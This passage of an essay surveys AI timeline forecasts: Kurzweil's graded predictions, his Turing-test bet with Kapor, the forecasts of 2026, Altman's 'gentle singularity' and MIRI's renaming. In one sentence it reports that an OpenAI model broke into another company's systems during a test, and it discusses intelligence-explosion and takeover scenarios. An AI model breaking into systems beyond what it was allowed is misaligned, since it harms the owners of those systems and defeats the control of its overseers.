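A collection of failed forecasts can't show how often forecasters fail, and people have also been wrong by expecting too little of AI. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, but he also wrongly suspected that digital computers were already near their limits.

Vinge's range ends in 2030, so it is still open. In the same paper, he made the bolder claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. That claim is almost impossible to judge, since the means could exist for years before anyone worked out how to use them.

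Sceptical forecasts can also be wrong, and by a larger margin. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030. In 1965 Good expected it within 35 years, so the actual wait of 65 years would be less than twice his estimate. In 2008 Aaronson expected it to take "many more centuries or millennia". Even if he meant only 200 years, his estimate would be about nine times the actual wait of 22 years. In *The Singularity Is Far* he did allow for "black swans", meaning breakthroughs nobody sees coming, and he offered his estimate only as what he would say if "forced at gunpoint to guess".

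In 2022 Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In 2023 Chalmers wrote that the next decade might well bring AI systems that were serious candidates for consciousness, even if human-level AI took longer. Neither step is a new forecast for human-level AI, but Aaronson's would be odd if he still expected it to take centuries. If human-level AI does come before 2040, Chalmers will be surprised, as he said, but his argument will still hold, because it allowed for a wait of centuries without requiring one.

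### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than the others, on subjects from computer chips to roads. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 of his own predictions. He judged 115 correct and another 12 essentially correct, which gives the 86 per cent that his admirers often quote. He gave himself 94 per cent on the 108 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

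Other people have given the same book much lower grades. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. One of the nine rated all 172. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, also rated them. In 2020, 34 volunteers used the same scale to rate 105 predictions the book made for 2019.

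| Who graded | What they graded | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | – | – |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 172 statements about 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Half of all the ratings for 2019 were a plain "false", the lowest grade on the scale.

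Part of the gap between Kurzweil and his graders comes from how they counted. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, while Armstrong counted 172. For example, the book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A single grade for the whole sentence would have been harsher. In other places, splitting lowers the score, because one wrong assumption can make four statements false if they all depend on it.

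Vague wording accounts for more of the gap. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also had difficulty scoring his predictions. If Kurzweil wrote that something would be common, he could later count the prediction as correct if shops sold it at all, while a volunteer might count it as wrong because ordinary homes didn't have it.

Even allowing for both problems, the outside ratings count against the 86 per cent, since both groups put Kurzweil below half. But a low percentage doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, because a forecaster could score higher by making only easy predictions, which are less informative. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was much better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific and many were bold. He is probably right, although nobody has a good way to calculate what chance would be. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated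 most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue, which many people could have predicted. The ones they unanimously rated false were mostly about virtual reality, including an "all-enveloping tactile environment" that would fully convince its users.

A reader who commented on Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil expected too much of hardware and biology and did better on software. Live captions, translation apps and reliable speech recognition arrived only shortly before his 2019 deadline, but few people in 1999 would have predicted them by extending current trends. Some of his predictions for 2009 seem to describe 2019 better. If Kurzweil is always ten years early, his Singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, the forty years from 2005 to 2045 become eighty, and it moves to 2085. The volunteers' ratings aren't enough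 to tell which adjustment is right, and other predictions of his may never come true.

His predictions about AI have done better than this pattern suggests. He predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. His prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was the one people mocked most in 1999, and it now looks like one of his safest.

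A forecast can also come true close to its predicted date by luck. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. That hadn't happened by 2019, but it did for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic that had nothing to do with accelerating returns.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

One of Kurzweil's forecasts has unusually exact terms because he bet money on it. In 2002 he bet Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. According to *How hard should the Turing test be? (2014)*, $20,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

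Turing left many details open, so the two men had to fill them in. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each hold or fill one seat, and together they choose someone neutral for the third.
2. The committee picks three human judges and three human contestants, whom the judges must not know. A single computer competes against the three people.
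3. Each judge exchanges typed messages with each of the four for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Participants may not have brain implants or help from another computer. This rule matters more for Kurzweil than for most people, because he expects the distinction between humans and machines to disappear.

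Computers have since passed easier versions of the Turing test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing one, but Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and did not claim the money. He expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

The best test so far was much more careful. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, from UC San Diego, describes an experiment with nearly 500 participants. Each judge chatted with a person and a language model at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges mistook GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for the person 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, but only 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

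Most of those conversations lasted five minutes, and in a repeat of the study they lasted 15. Kurzweil and Kapor's judges, chosen by a committee, get two hours with each contestant. A model can keep up a character for five minutes by being casual and making a few mistakes. Over two hours, a good judge could return to earlier answers, teach the contestant a new game, or look for knowledge that no single person would have.

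No one has announced a settlement, so the bet is still open. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the question to the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters in October 2025 gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. On a related Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, their median date was May 2029, with a one-in-four chance of a date after October 2033. The forecasters probably considered the second test much harder, since the two forecasts are difficult to reconcile otherwise. A small change in the definition of "the Turing test" can therefore move the date by years.

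If Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor, the result will show less about machine intelligence than the two once thought. The San Diego researchers found that models passed the Turing test by being sociable and fallible rather than clever, and concluded that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is. A superintelligence that nobody had trained to imitate people could fail it.

### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

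Kevin Kelly, who argued that exponential curves have no special point, also named the Maes–Garreau law, which expresses a common suspicion that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just inside the forecaster's lifetime. The law is partly named after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. In 1993 she listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, she found that the predicted dates matched the years in which those colleagues would turn seventy.

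The evidence came from a handful of Maes's colleagues. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on 95 dated predictions from a collection of 257 statements about AI. They compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no such pattern. Many forecasters expected AI to arrive long before or long after they were likely to die.

Regardless of when they were writing, more than a third of the forecasters in the study predicted that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later. A date in that range is soon enough to interest readers, but the forecast can't be checked for years.

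Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also reported, wrongly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. The finding became well known and suggested that experts knew nothing special about timing. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed.

The early forecasters in the table above don't fit Maes's pattern very well either. Good would have been 84 at his deadline, Vinge 86 and Yudkowsky 42. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, and he takes large numbers of supplements in the hope of living that long. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he expects medicine to start adding more than a year to life expectancy every year by the end of this decade. Someone who expects to live indefinitely will expect to be alive at any date he predicts, so Kurzweil's forecast can't be used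 to test the pattern.

Even if the law were true, it would explain only why people believe a date. Someone who badly wants to see the Singularity may still have read the chip prices correctly. Wishful thinking is a good reason to check the evidence more carefully, but Ben's critics still have to find a mistake in his evidence.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In September 2026 Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the merger by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Other forecasters have changed their dates considerably, almost all of them to earlier years.

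Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, once gave a 60 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He expects it to match the best AI researchers sooner, within a couple of years and possibly within months.

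Patel's main new evidence is mathematics. In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the answer. Patel argues that AI research is like this too, because companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model and don't need a theory of why it works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its components were already known, and a tireless system that had read everything might have combined them sooner. A researcher friend of Patel's thinks someone could have done so two years earlier.

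In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same results. He thinks the creative core of mathematics is finding new concepts, not proofs, and that nobody has explained how a system that optimizes for a fixed goal could invent calculus. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to find new concepts, but replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without it and that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does.

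That is a fair reply about concepts, but the comparison with mathematics has another weakness. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas testing a method for training AI ties up scarce chips. AI research could therefore progress more slowly than mathematics even if AI is equally good at both.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts Patel's date for a similar reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Erdil said the main disagreement was whether better AI could keep improving AI for a long time on a fixed supply of chips and data. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed AI forecasts, put that chance above 50 per cent. He thinks it slightly more likely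 than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

Erdil and Kokotajlo both noticed that their numbers aren't very far apart. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 60 per cent and Erdil's is 20. Reaching 2029 without an explosion is then twice as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's, while an explosion by then is three times as likely on Kokotajlo's. Either result should shift an undecided observer somewhat, but neither would show that one man had been foolish.

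Erdil has probably changed his forecast too. A 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would mean about 2055. A title isn't a careful forecast, and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) may not mean the same as full automation. Still, a sceptic whose median forecast is now 14 years away holds a very different view from Aaronson's in 2008.

The shortest forecast comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. That condition makes the forecast harder to score, because if companies pause, as Christiano wants, nobody will learn whether he was right.

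These people are not all forecasting the same thing.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three by late 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research becomes fully automatic | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
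| Metaculus, October 2025 | AI and human intelligence reach parity | 96 per cent before 2040 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI | 2045 |

Kurzweil's date of 2045 was extreme in 2005 and is now the latest in the table. It looks cautious only because it is for a merger, which the others aren't forecasting. His forecast for AI alone is 2029, a year before Patel's. If Patel is right, Ana's superintelligence will arrive about 15 years before Ben's forecast can be checked.

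Wording can matter even more than that. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to take over every one by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. The survey is three years old and came before most of the progress that changed Patel's mind.

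If forecasters already take account of everything they know, new evidence should push their dates later about as often as earlier. A long run of moves to earlier dates suggests that the old dates were too late, that forecasters are copying one another, or both. Patel's date moved by years in about three months, so it may well move again. Some people who use AI at work every day see nothing like what he describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), one of them asked whether he had a real job. Patel agreed that current models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this limits how much they can do.

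### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman's statements are hard to place on a list of dated forecasts because he says the singularity has already begun but describes it as gradual. His June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Four months earlier, Elon Musk had said humanity was only "on the event horizon". In July 2026, Altman said that we are now in the singularity.

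The rest of the post is calmer than its first line. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", and that exponential progress looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. Kelly had made almost the same observation, but used it to argue that there was no singularity to wait for. Altman also called AI's help to researchers a "larval version" of self-improvement, and said it wasn't the same as AI rewriting its own code without help.

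Critics have objected to both statements. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), point out that a language model can't change itself while it runs. An OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems during a test in July learned nothing from the break-in. To make a better model, people have to start another training run, with new data and enormous amounts of power.

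The first part of this objection is weak. Good's machine designs a better successor rather than rewriting itself, and a model with fixed settings could do that. The second part is stronger, because people still decide when to train a new model and what to aim for. Klainerman compares this to biology, where chemists can produce many of the parts of a living cell but nobody has assembled them into a cell that keeps itself going. AI has similarly improved some parts of the process that produces AI, but Klainerman thinks this is a long way from a process that needs no people.

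Altman concedes most of that by using the word "larval". He and Klainerman largely agree about what AI did in 2025 but disagree about whether the beginning of a process should be called by the name of its end. The image of an event horizon implies more than a beginning, though, since nothing that crosses one can come back. Christiano's call for a pause makes sense only if companies can still stop. If they can, we aren't past the point of no return, even if AI has started to improve AI.

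"We are in the singularity" also can't fail in the way Ben's forecast can, because faster progress would mean the singularity is continuing and slower progress would mean it is gentle. To be testable, the claim needs dated predictions, which Altman gives elsewhere in the post. He expected systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world, perhaps in 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 bear out the first prediction, unless "insight" has to mean a new concept of the kind Klainerman has in mind. The second is still open, but the outcome won't tell us much about the singularity, because Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, also expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

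## Why AI safety researchers distanced themselves from Kurzweil

Altman and other company heads now use the word "singularity" freely, but in the 2000s and 2010s several of the people most worried about superintelligence were trying to distance themselves from it. They disagreed with Kurzweil, who favoured the word, about how AI would develop, and they found that using it made other people stop listening.

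In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, recalls that a friend pointed him to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in autumn 2005. He found the book astonishing but, like his peers, assumed that Kurzweil was crazy. A year later he began to follow the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000. He took its ideas more seriously than Kurzweil's but was embarrassed to mention the institute because the word "Singularity" in its name set off "insanity alarms" in listeners.

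Studying computer science at first made Tomasik more sceptical, because machine learning looked like statistics with a more exciting name. After he learned some cognitive science, the brain also seemed to him to work through many simple processes that look unintelligent up close, so he came to see the difference between existing programs and a brain as one of degree. He now thought it about 75 per cent likely that humans would produce at least human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring a major disaster such as nuclear war.

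That is close to Ana's view, with a probability and a generous time limit added. Tomasik opens the same essay by predicting that AI will transform the world later this century, so the 300 years don't mean he expected a long wait. He also thought it fairly uncontroversial that technology would keep accelerating for some time. Tomasik first judged Kurzweil by his own peers' attitudes, not by finding a mistake in the book.

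### Yudkowsky's differences with Kurzweil

Yudkowsky's objections were more specific. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan recalls that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. In a later interview, Horgan asked how Yudkowsky's vision differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky answered with a list. The table compares some of his answers with Kurzweil's positions.

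| Question | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Can hardware trends date AI? | Yes, along with progress in brain science | No, because AI is a software problem |
| Where will the software come from? | In 2005, from reverse-engineering the brain | Not from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes didn't look like birds |
| Will people merge with machines? | Yes, and that is how they will keep up | Merging is an unlikely source of the first superhuman minds |
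| Is technology in general speeding up? | Yes, by the law of accelerating returns | The changes from 1930 to 1970 were bigger than those from 1970 to 2010 |
| Will the trend hold once AI is smarter than people? | Yes, until at least 2045 | No, such AI "breaks your graphs" |
| Will it turn out well? | He is broadly optimistic | Not without hard work |

Most of these are disagreements about facts, and language models have since provided evidence for Yudkowsky's view on neuroscience. But the disagreement in the last row gave safety researchers a particular reason to keep their distance. Yudkowsky thought it was false to tell people they were headed for a wonderful future by default. An institute that asks donors to help prevent a catastrophe can't easily associate itself with someone who expects things to go well.

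Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in a comment under Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far*. He wrote that Kurzweil saw no role for self-improving AI except to maintain the curve he had already drawn. Taken literally, this is unfair, since Kurzweil does describe machines that redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, but it is a good criticism of the 2045 date. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and then extends the same curve of computing power for another 16 years, which assumes that machines helping with the design would hardly change it.

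In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to explain why a curve is no substitute for understanding what produces it. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The reaction dies away if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows by itself if k is above 1.

In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a control rod out of a uranium pile in steps. After each step, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Someone who knew only the graph would have expected it to level off again after the next step. Fermi had calculated k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, from the physics. He ordered the rod out another foot and announced that this time the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction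 down. k was then only 1.0006, and the count would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not been released late.

Yudkowsky asks whether k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, is above 1 when an AI improves itself. He doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium, and he admits that nobody understands AI well enough to do Fermi's calculation for it. Kurzweil's charts can't be used to answer the question, because they show people improving computers, not AI improving itself.

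Yudkowsky also disliked what people associated with the word "singularity". In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he separated the three schools of thought, he complained that people mashed them into "Singularity paste". It annoyed him even more when someone read a blog post about a newspaper article, missed all three ideas and concluded that it was all a "geek religion". He had some reason to worry, since even Aaronson, a fairly sympathetic critic, wrote of the "Singulatarian religion", and the first commenter on Aaronson's post accused Kurzweil of "raging nutjobbery". By the time of the later interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky had stopped using the word because he thought it had too many incompatible meanings.

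### The Singularity Institute changes its name

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its own statements, the organisation gave a more ordinary reason for the new name than a public break with Kurzweil.

The institute and Kurzweil had worked together on the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Kurzweil helped to start in 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists Kurzweil, Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the conference's past speakers and puts the usual audience at more than 800. Chalmers has written that an invitation to the 2009 meeting spurred him to think further about the subject. This helped lead to his paper a year later, the best-known defence of the view without Kurzweil's dates.

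In December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Institute's brand, the Summit and the web domain singularity.org. Kurzweil was a co-founder and the chancellor of Singularity University, which teaches business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies. The Singularity Institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that it would change its name as part of the deal, to reduce confusion between the two brands. Most of the money would go into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", which would work on making advanced AI safe. After focusing largely on building a movement for 12 years, the institute wanted to spend much more on research.

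MIRI (2013) gave the same reason when it announced its new name and added another from its market research. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI deliberately chose a bland name, like those of university departments. Its mission remained to make sure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

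None of these statements criticises Kurzweil, and the sale alone explains why the institute needed a new name. The remark about awkward researchers suggests that the institute may also have been glad to drop the old one. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, the institute changed its name while Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, was improving its professionalism and its reputation with donors.

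In Singularity University's announcement, Muehlhauser came closest to Yudkowsky's complaint when he said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, when the institute set out to study self-improving AI. The buyer planned to broaden it further, with conference sessions on energy, biotechnology, nanotechnology and design. The institute left the word to Kurzweil's side and continued to focus on the intelligence explosion.

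### "Superintelligence" and "AGI"

Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" in the opening pages of *Superintelligence*. He wrote that people had used it confusedly, in many senses, and that it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura" of techno-utopianism. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion, quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and said that the case for taking such an explosion seriously didn't have to rest on fitting curves to past growth.

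According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Bostrom had himself become a transhumanist two decades earlier. The movement expected accelerating technology to bring about drastic change, perhaps in a single transformation called the Singularity.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that Bostrom had changed the tone much more than the ideas. In *Superintelligence*, a review essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) found nearly all of the book's big ideas in Yudkowsky's earlier posts. He saw Bostrom as writing for the "sober, buttoned-down grown-up world" rather than for Yudkowsky's audience of young enthusiasts. Goertzel said much the same of Chalmers, whose core arguments he considered familiar to anyone who had read Vinge and Kurzweil, but he credited Chalmers with showing that the argument holds even if the concept of intelligence is vague.

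If Goertzel is right, the idea became respectable without much new evidence for it. But people's expectations of AI had changed along with the tone. When Goertzel used to tell people he was building AGI, meaning machines with general abilities at the human level and beyond, they would tell him he was nuts. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it. He attributed this to the recent successes of more specialized AI.

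"AGI" and "superintelligence" refer to kinds of machine, while "singularity" refers to a moment in history, so someone using the first two terms can discuss whether such a machine is possible and safe without saying when it will arrive or what trend will lead to it. The new terms did not end disagreements about timing. Goertzel agreed with Bostrom, and disagreed with Kurzweil, in expecting much less than 16 years between human-level AI and a transformed world.

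Chalmers instead kept the word "singularity" and tried to make it respectable. He noted that academics had largely ignored Good's paper despite Good's eminence, and that most later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at the Singularity Institute's workshops. He suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had perhaps put academics off, which he thought was a shame.

The topic's speculative nature can't be the whole explanation, since philosophers readily discuss brains in vats. Eden also blamed confusion. Journalists mixed up his two scenarios, one in which machines become superhuman and one in which humans merge with them. Films added to the confusion, and some critics attributed film plots about robot uprisings to writers who had carefully rejected them.

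### Kurzweil's law as destiny

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they have different beliefs about history, which technical evidence can't settle. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect a transformation, with sceptics, and divide each camp into a strong and a weak form.

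| Position | Belief | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | AI is certain to transform society | Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Weak transformationalist | It probably will, but nobody can guarantee it | Bostrom |
| Weak sceptic | Long-run forecasting is possible, but growth will probably level off | Modis |
| Strong sceptic | Nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu |

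Fisher and Severini think everyone in this debate has to answer three questions, whether openly or not. Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could we recognise it? How long a period can a forecaster sensibly consider? Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them back?

Fisher and Severini point out that Kurzweil extends his law far beyond computers, back to the Big Bang and forward to a time when intelligence fills the universe. He calls the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity our "destiny". They also found a forerunner in the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how quickly coal production was doubling. Adams later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

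Kurzweil's claim that the universe has a purpose is closer to faith than to forecasting, because no measurement of chip prices could show it. It also leaves little room for a war or a ban to stop AI, whereas Ana's view allows for either. Fisher and Severini also criticise the sceptics' curves. Modis fitted an S-curve to early internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent and is still rising.

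Their scheme fits Ana's view less well. They place both Kurzweil's law and the intelligence explosion in a "Singularity" world, where innovation outpaces its bottlenecks. They also say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Ana's view requires only that AI gets good enough at improving AI, not that growth is exponential or that other fields progress.

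Fisher and Severini cite Altman and Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, as examples of Kurzweil's heirs. In a 2021 essay, Altman wrote of "Moore's Law for everything" and called the resulting future unstoppable. Suleyman distances himself from the singularity movement, but Fisher and Severini argue that he still treats technology's exponential growth as automatic. They warn that such beliefs can be partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable will race to build it first.

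Altman has since started using the word "singularity", but not for a merger in 2045, so his use of it doesn't mean that Kurzweil won the argument. Suleyman, on this account, avoids the word but keeps Kurzweil's curve.

### The charge of retreat

Kurzweil named a year, drew a curve and said how much intelligence would multiply, so anyone can check whether he was right. Critics can argue that defenders of Ana's view kept the exciting conclusion but removed everything that could prove them wrong.

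Fisher and Severini make a narrower version of the charge against Bostrom. He rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil but took his dates from surveys of AI experts. Many of those experts had probably absorbed ideas about the singularity, so using the surveys would hide the old assumptions and make them look scientific. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran, and only 31 per cent of the people invited replied.

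Those are good reasons to distrust the surveys, but they don't show what the respondents believed or why. The charge also concerns only Bostrom's evidence about when superintelligence might arrive. Good's argument that it could arrive doesn't depend on the surveys.

Yudkowsky's history is better evidence of a retreat. In his 1996 essay, which gave 2021 as the date, he combined current computing speeds, their doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power, which is essentially Kurzweil's method. He later abandoned that method, telling Horgan that nobody can time AI with Moore's law, but he kept the conclusion. He disowned the essay more than a decade before 2021, so he wasn't reacting to a failed prediction.

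People who hold the moderate view have been accused of inventing it to avoid embarrassment. The main reply is that Good published the argument in 1965, before Kurzweil wrote his first book in the 1980s. Good also gave a date, but he didn't derive an intelligence explosion from a curve. Kurzweil later combined Good's reasoning with his law of accelerating returns, so people who drop the law are returning to an older argument rather than salvaging Kurzweil's. This history answers the accusation, but it doesn't show that the view is true or that anyone can test it.

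Dropping details also makes a claim more likely to be true. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky objected to the "cyborg" part, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving this century, and that if it does, there is a one-in-five chance that people will merge with it. Ana's outcome then has a 50 per cent chance, while a merger has only a 10 per cent chance, and adding a specific date would lower that further. The critics are right, though, that Ana's claim is safer because it tells us less, and that it sets no deadline by which it could be proved wrong.

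The reasoning behind the view can still be tested. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky proposed that each side should state how it thinks the returns on improving intelligence behave and which historical facts would rule out its position. As an example, he told Horgan that if people can't push AI much past the human level because they are only human themselves, chess programs should have become much harder to improve once they overtook the best players. He said that this hadn't happened.

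This is compatible with Thorstad's point that chess programs met no barrier at the human level, but needed more computing power for each further gain than for the last. Their progress counts against human ability being a ceiling, but it doesn't show whether AI that designs AI would improve explosively or slowly.

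## What each position commits a believer to

Many people hold views between Ana's and Ben's. Cara, for example, thinks superintelligence will arrive by 2035, because AI is taking over AI research so quickly. She has no opinion about the history of technology or whether people will merge with machines. The table compares Ana's small-s view, Cara's dated forecast and Ben's belief in everything Kurzweil predicts.

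| | Ana (small-s view) | Cara (dated forecast) | Ben (Kurzweil's full position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be true | AI can surpass people, and AI that helps to build AI can go far beyond them | Superintelligence arrives by 2035, so nothing stops it before then | Computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially, AI reaches human level by 2029, and people merge with it by about 2045 |
| What the believer may deny | Any particular year, the law of accelerating returns, merger, a good outcome | The law of accelerating returns, merger, a good outcome, and that AI does much of the work | That growth ever becomes infinite, and that machines will replace people |
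| What would count against it | AI does AI research for decades, with plenty of money and chips, and stays close to human level | 2036 begins without superintelligence | No human-level AI by the end of 2029, a lasting stall in the price of computing, or no merger by 2045 |
| Will people merge with AI? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes |
| Will it turn out well? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably, though Kurzweil accepts that technology could go badly wrong |

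Ben has the most to defend, partly because merging people with AI requires more than good AI. According to BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil's singularity would also require a far better understanding of intelligence and of people's ability to merge with technology. If surgeons never found a safe way to connect AI to a brain, Ben would be wrong, but Ana and Cara could still be right.

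### Which claims follow from which

If Ben is right about everything, Ana is right too, because Kurzweil expects machines to surpass people and then redesign themselves. This holds even if people merge with machines and become the most intelligent beings, because Chalmers sets the human standard at today's level and counts anyone whose mind has non-biological parts as artificial. On his definition, someone whose brain implants made them more intelligent than anyone alive today would count as greater-than-human AI. He suspects that such people would be only a first stage, because biological brains are slow and their structure may limit what implants can add.

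The small-s view can be right even if Kurzweil is wrong about the year, the law of accelerating returns, the merger of humans and machines, and the benefits. But if AI can't far surpass humans, both views are wrong.

Cara's forecast and Ana's view don't imply each other. People might build a superintelligence by 2035 with little help from AI. Cara would then be right, but Ana would be wrong about how it happens. A forecast of human-level AI commits a person to even less, since AI could reach that level and stop improving.

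Cara does claim more than Ana in one respect, because she says superintelligence will come, while Ana says it will come unless something stops it. Suppose Cara thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that governments will ban advanced AI and enforce the ban until after 2035. Then she can't consistently give superintelligence by 2035 more than a 60 per cent chance. Ana can expect the ban to work, and even campaign for it, without changing her view.

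Some combinations of beliefs are inconsistent whatever the numbers. Nobody can consistently hold Ana's view and also think that human intelligence is close to the highest possible. Nor can anyone consistently say that the world after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable and also promise that disease will end or warn that humans will die out.

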